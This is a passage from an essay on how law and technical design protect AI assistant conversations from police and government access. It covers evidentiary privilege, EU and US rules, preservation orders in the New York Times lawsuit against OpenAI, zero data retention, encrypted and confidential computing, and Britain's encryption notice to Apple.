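The strongest precedent for Altman is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy. The Court reasoned that patients would not speak openly without a privilege, so granting one would lose the courts little evidence. That reasoning only partly fits AI assistants, because hundreds of millions of people already confide in them without a privilege, and granting one would lose the courts a good deal of evidence. The fall in sensitive Wikipedia reading after the Snowden disclosures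 suggests that people could confide less in AI assistants as more of them hear about cases like Heppner's.

Therapists and lawyers also owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences, whereas a provider may scan conversations, train models on them and report users to the police. OpenAI has its own interest in a privilege, which could keep damaging chats out of lawsuits against the company, depending on how legislators wrote it. Families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, need to see what ChatGPT told the killer. A law could avoid blocking such evidence by letting only the user claim the privilege and by excluding plans for violence, as the rules for therapists and lawyers do in various forms.

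A narrower privilege might cover only medical, legal and psychological conversations. This would be awkward to apply to the student's ten-minute chat, which a judge would have to divide into a medical part, a legal part and the rest. Even a broad privilege would do little against surveillance, because it governs what a court may hear, and an agency that wants to know who is organising a protest may never intend to go to court.

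### European rules

European law puts more weight than American law on how serious the crime is. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case about an Estonian convicted of several thefts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on phone records that allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. It held that police may get them only to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. A court or another independent body must approve the request first, and a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough. An American warrant also needs a judge's approval, but the Fourth Amendment has no general rule that limits such searches to serious crimes.

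The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which applies from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. If the order is for content, a judge must issue or approve it, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. In many cross-border cases, the authorities where the provider is based receive a copy of the order and can refuse it on grounds such as press freedom or a clear breach of fundamental rights.

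An AI assistant might not count as a provider under this regulation. The regulation covers services that store or process data for their users if storage is a "defining component", a test that saved chat histories fit better than temporary chats. If the regulation applies, a French judge could send an order straight to OpenAI's Irish company instead of going through the Irish courts. That would be faster for the police and remove one opportunity to object.

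The rules are weaker for data that only identifies a user, which a prosecutor can order a provider to disclose for any crime. To name whoever typed a certain prompt, however, the provider has to search the contents of conversations, even though the prosecutor is only requesting an identity. European courts will have to decide which rules apply to such requests, and the weaker ones would be a poor fit.

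European law does not forbid mass surveillance outright either. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, but mainly because the safeguards were inadequate. It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the interception and supervises it throughout.

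### Where domestic law stops

Most of these protections depend on someone being able to object. A defendant can challenge a search at trial, but a person the police investigate and never charge has no trial, and a gag order may keep her from learning about the search. Google's fight over searches for the party headquarters stayed secret for about three years. *Carpenter* expressly did not consider collection for national security, and *Chatrie* does not address it. *Chatrie* also describes the intrusion as a demand for records, so agencies can still argue that the ruling does not stop them from buying data.

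In emergencies, the police can obtain data without a judge's prior approval. *Chatrie* may still allow a warrantless geofence search when the need is urgent enough, and when a provider volunteers chats in an emergency, only the provider decides beforehand whether the disclosure is justified. The EU regulation has a sensible safeguard for its emergency orders, though it covers only identifying data. Authorities that act without prior approval must seek it within 48 hours and delete the data if they do not get it. American law has no general equivalent for voluntary emergency disclosures.

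The Fourth Amendment restrains only American officials. It probably protects the student, who lives in the United States, but it generally does not protect foreigners abroad from American agencies. It also cannot stop Chinese police from reading what an American tells an assistant that stores its records in China. A law in New York or the European Union can punish a foreign company that does business there, but the company may face worse penalties at home for refusing its own government's demands.

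Some governments disregard court rulings against them. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a Telegram user's privacy with laws requiring messaging companies to store everyone's communications, give the security services access to them and help decrypt them. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia two years earlier, and Russia has kept its storage and access rules.

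## Technical safeguards and the pressure against them

Even a government that ignores its courts can't seize records that a company never kept. Google put Location History out of reach of geofence warrants by moving it to users' phones. AI providers could do something similar with conversations, but it is harder because a model has to read a prompt to answer it.

How well a design protects users depends on what the provider can still read, what it could hand over under a warrant, and what a government could order it to change. Privacy policies describe how a system works now and rarely cover changes a government could order, though the company that built the system can usually change it.

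### Deletion and the preservation order

The simplest safeguard is to delete chats quickly. But deletion takes time, and a warrant may cover data that is waiting to be erased. Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* describes a case where a user deleted an account three days after a judge had issued a warrant for it. The technology company had not yet preserved the data, so it went into a deletion queue, and the company found nothing with its usual tools. The company found some of the records after the government asked it to look again. The Justice Department still considered the response inadequate and pursued the company for contempt.

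A court can also suspend deletion for almost all of a service's users. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their models, and sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted themselves, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. The order covered free accounts, ordinary paid accounts and most software developers who used OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the versions for large companies and universities.

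OpenAI fought the order as an overreach. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that on 9 October Wang ended the duty to save new logs, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve data linked to websites that the publishers had flagged, more than 90 of them according to TechRound.

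OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access the stored data, and only to meet legal obligations. Those obligations include complying with criminal search warrants, so police could presumably request a deleted chat from those months, though no public case shows that they have.

In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders that OpenAI give the publishers 20 million of its users' chat logs. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the publishers' work instead, but Wang rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that she thought users' privacy was sufficiently protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details, a court order would restrict how the lawyers used the logs, and the sample was a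 small part of the tens of billions that OpenAI held. Removing names is the weakest of these protections. When AOL released search logs in 2006 with numbers in place of names, users could still be identified from their searches.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). By July the publishers were accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asking for penalties (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, it gives a company that expects lawsuits a reason to delete less data than its users would like.

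### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. The preservation order that overrode OpenAI's ordinary deletion for months did not affect customers with this arrangement, because OpenAI had no stored prompts or outputs of theirs to preserve. This is fairly good evidence that the safeguard works.

Providers mainly offer zero retention to businesses that build on their models. A student using the ordinary phone app doesn't get it. If she uses a clinic's assistant instead, the clinic may have a zero-retention agreement with the AI company and still keep every conversation on its own computers, where police can obtain them with a warrant. Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI, for instance, may keep an image for human review if its filter suspects child sexual abuse.

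The provider also handles readable text while the model is working, so a government could order it to start recording. American police can already get wiretap orders for communications as they happen, though they must show more than for an ordinary warrant. No such order against an AI assistant is publicly known. If a court approved one, zero retention would protect what the customer typed before the order but not after it.

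### Models on the user's own device

If the model runs on the student's phone or laptop, the provider need not receive her conversation. A provider that does not receive it has nothing to hand over, search or report to the police. Investigators would have to get into the device.

The cost is ability, mostly because of memory. A model consists of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and developers can squeeze each one into about half a byte:

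- 3 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 GB, which fits on a recent phone
- 70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB, which needs an expensive laptop
- 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB, which needs a server

The middle figure is the size of Llama 3.3, the model that researchers used to profile people from their ChatGPT histories, so someone with a good laptop can run a quite capable model if they don't mind waiting for answers. A model small enough for a phone contains less information and makes more mistakes. It could tell the student to have the lump examined, but she would be unwise to trust it on how an arrest affects a visa. If it looks up the current rules online, the search engine receives her question.

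A government could order the company behind a built-in assistant to release an update that copies users' conversations. It can't easily do this to a model that someone has downloaded and runs offline with software they control. Running a model this way is probably the strongest protection available to people who can manage the setup and accept weaker answers.

### Encrypted history

Some assistants, such as Lumo from the Swiss email company Proton, encrypt stored chats with a key that only the user has. Under a warrant, the company could hand over account details and encrypted chats, but it could not run a reverse search through old conversations.

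A model can't read encrypted text, so when a user sends a message, her app has to decrypt the conversation and send it in a form the model can read. It usually sends the earlier messages too, because the model needs them for context. If she writes 20 messages in one chat, the servers may therefore process the first one 20 times, and a provider under orders to record her could copy the text at any of those times. Encrypting stored chats therefore works well against a demand for past conversations, but much less well against an order to collect future ones.

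### Confidential computing

Confidential computing means processing data inside protected hardware that is meant to keep the operator from reading it. It tries to close the gap that encrypted history leaves open. The designs differ, but the basic procedure is as follows:

1. **Sealed hardware.** The server's chips isolate the part of the machine where the model runs, typically by encrypting its memory, so that the operator's staff and other software can't look inside.
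2. **Proof of the software.** When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into it.
3. **A public log.** The provider publishes the fingerprints of its approved software in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. Researchers can compare the entries with the software itself.
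4. **The check.** Before sending anything, the user's app verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either is wrong, it refuses to connect.
5. **The answer.** The app encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed part of that server can open it. The model replies, and the software discards the conversation.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is the best-known example. It handles requests too difficult for the model on the phone. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address. This makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a chosen person's requests to it. In June 2026, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, repeated that Apple neither stores nor has access to the requests and that outside researchers can keep checking this, according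 to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*.

By then Apple had rebuilt its assistant, Siri, on a custom version of Google's Gemini that runs on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). Apple says Siri does not use the systems that serve Google's own customers, so a warrant to Google for someone's Gemini history should not turn up their Siri conversations. But users now have to trust Nvidia's hardware as well as Apple's.

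Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would have undone that protection. An outside company hosts the log of approved software so that Meta can't quietly rewrite it. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google-designed chips for some features on its Pixel phones. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found that it robustly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google, as a whole organisation, decided otherwise. A government order could lead Google to make that decision.

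Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messenger Signal, created Confer, an assistant that applies the method to whole conversations. Confer also encrypts saved chats with a key from the user's device and publishes its code. It relies on models that anyone can download, so its answers are probably somewhat worse than those of the best commercial assistants.

If these systems work as described, the provider has no text to hand over, only account details and perhaps the times and sizes of requests. But they depend on hardware in which researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses that let an attacker extract protected data, often with physical access to the machine. Manufacturers fix some of these weaknesses and say their products were not meant to protect against others. Physical access matters more than usual here because the company that users are trying to keep out often owns the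 building where the servers are.

### Ordering a company to change its software

Suppose a government ordered one of these providers to copy every conversation about a protest. The provider would have to write new server software, which would have a new fingerprint. Users' apps would reject the software until the provider added that fingerprint to the public log, where researchers could see it. A gag order could stop the company from explaining the entry, but the entry would have to remain public for the apps to accept the software.

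That is a real obstacle, but a fingerprint shows only that something has changed. To learn what changed, researchers need the software and enough time to study it, and companies that update their servers every few weeks add many entries for harmless changes. The provider also usually controls the app that does the checking, and could send out a new version that skips the check or makes a second copy of the prompt. Somebody would probably notice if everybody received that version, but a change aimed at one account would be harder to catch, as InterSecLab's findings on the Russian messenger Max suggest. An assistant that runs in a web browser is even more exposed, because the browser may download new code at each visit.

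American courts have never settled how far the government can go in ordering such changes. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case when it found another way to unlock the phone.

### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a server could answer a question without decrypting it. If the student wants a server to add 3 and 4 without learning either number, she can add a secret 50 to the first and a secret 20 to the second, then send 53 and 24. The server returns 77, and she subtracts 70 to get 7. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this idea to both addition and multiplication, which is enough to run a language model. The provider would see only scrambled text going in and out, and would not need sealed hardware.

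Computing on encrypted data is slow because the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals, and each operation adds a little noise that the server has to clear before it corrupts the answer. Slowdowns of a thousand times or more are common. At 10,000 times, a reply that normally takes five seconds would take almost 14 hours. Apple uses the method for small tasks such as matching landmarks in photos against a database, but it is still far from practical for a large assistant.

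Even a fast version would have one weak point, because the user's app holds the key and a government could still order a change to the app.

### The British order to Apple

Britain has already used a power of this kind against encrypted storage. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the government had ordered Apple to keep the ability to provide anything users worldwide had stored in iCloud, its online storage service. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and companies that receive one may not talk about it, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*.

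Apple normally keeps the keys to iCloud backups in its own data centres, so it can open the backups. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for backups, photos and notes only on the user's devices. Within weeks of the report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) found that it was still unavailable to them on 21 November 2026. Apple has told existing British users that they will have to switch the setting off to keep using iCloud, but as of that date it had not announced a deadline.

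American officials objected strongly. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China, and five members of Congress asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court that hears such cases, not to decide Apple's challenge in secret. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the notice and issued another that covered only British users. Apple's first challenge ended because the circumstances had changed, and by August 2026 the company had brought a new one (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*).

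On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. It rejected the argument that even admitting this would damage national security. The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal will not hear arguments on whether it is lawful until the first half of 2027, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

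The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home or parcels, and that online storage should be no different. It says Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice only requires the company to "maintain the ability to do so". This is a reasonable point about suspects, but the notice affects every British customer who wanted the setting, and once Apple holds someone's keys, a hacker or another government may be able to exploit that.

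There is no public evidence that Britain has served a notice like this on an AI company, but the secrecy rules could keep such a notice from becoming public. One question for the tribunal is whether ministers can use the Act to control which security features a company offers. If they can, they might be able to require an AI company to keep its assistant's chat histories readable, provided the Act covers that company.

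### The conflict with abuse detection

Safety is also a good reason to want readable chats. A provider that can't read them will miss threats that it might otherwise report to the police. OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack, and under confidential computing its reviewers could not have read the conversations. Abdalla reports that participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion saw a trade-off between keeping data for safety work and keeping less of it for privacy.

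Some safety measures can still work inside sealed hardware without a human reading the conversation. The model can refuse to help build a bomb, and a filter running next to it can end the conversation and show a crisis line's number. That might satisfy the provision in Canada's bill that would require assistants to do both. But the police would not hear about the user, and the provider would find it hard to spot someone who returned under a new account or spread a plan across several chats.

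A company could let the filter send an alert with the relevant text attached. Everyone else's chats would stay private, but a government could then demand new categories of alert. Apple ran into this problem after it announced a plan in 2021 to have iPhones check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Critics warned that governments would add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A public log would at least let outsiders see that somebody had changed the filter, but that would not help much if the list of forbidden subjects was secret.

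EFF wants AI companies to minimise the data police can obtain, since companies that store a lot about their users will eventually receive demands for it. This is sound advice for ordinary conversations, but it is harder to accept when a stored chat is the only warning of a murder.

### The Justice Department's memo

On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, gave federal prosecutors another reason to ask about missing records. His memo explains how they should judge a company's compliance programme, the internal controls meant to prevent and detect crime, when the company develops or uses AI. They should check whether its records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions people gave, the decisions they made and what the system did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the memo names zero data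 retention as a choice prosecutors should examine to see whether it was reasonable given the risks. They should also ask whether the company kept other evidence.

The memo does not ban zero data retention. It "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records, as quoted by Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*. The announcement, the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), doesn't mention retention at all. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

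The questions have a sensible purpose. If an AI agent changes a supplier's contract and places an order overnight, investigators can't interview it the way they would an employee, so the company's records may be the only account of what happened. A company can often keep such records without storing people's conversations. The clinic could log that its assistant booked an appointment at 9:14, and who authorised it, without keeping what the student said about her neck.

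Cautious lawyers may still recommend keeping everything, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it. If a clinic keeps records to protect itself, investigators can then obtain them with a warrant and use them against one of its patients. Robinson considers it unsettled how prosecutors will treat companies that keep few records because privacy law requires it. On 5 December the memo was only two days old, so it was too early to know whether it had changed what companies store.

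### Which routes each safeguard closes

All of these designs depend on a provider that wants to protect its users, or is at least free to. Where the state controls the assistant, it can set the retention period, hold the keys and approve the software, and a public log is of little use to people who have to install the app anyway. A Russian with a good laptop could put her private questions to a downloaded model, but this protects her only while she stays off the state's assistant, and she might still need Max to enrol her child in school.

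| Safeguard | Demand for a known person's chats | Reverse search | Referral | State-controlled assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick deletion | Leaves only recent chats, unless an order to preserve them comes first | Leaves only recent chats to search | Little help, because filters can read a chat before it is deleted | No help: the state sets the retention period |
| Zero data retention | Leaves no past chats with the provider, apart from exceptions; a business customer may have copies | Leaves almost nothing to search at the provider | Some help, though filters can still run during the chat | No help: the state can require logging |
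| Model on the user's device | Police need the device | Provider has nothing to search | Prevents it, unless the app sends reports | No help: the state controls the app and its updates |
| Encrypted history | Protects stored chats, but not new messages while the model reads them | Protects stored chats | Little help, because filters can read new messages | No help: the state can keep the keys |
| Confidential computing | Leaves account details, unless the hardware fails or the software changes | Prevents searches of text, with the same exceptions | Prevents most, unless a filter sends alerts | No help: the state approves the software |
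| Computation on encrypted data | Leaves account details, but is too slow for large assistants | Would prevent searches of text | Would prevent most, unless the app sends reports | No help: the state can change the app that holds the key |
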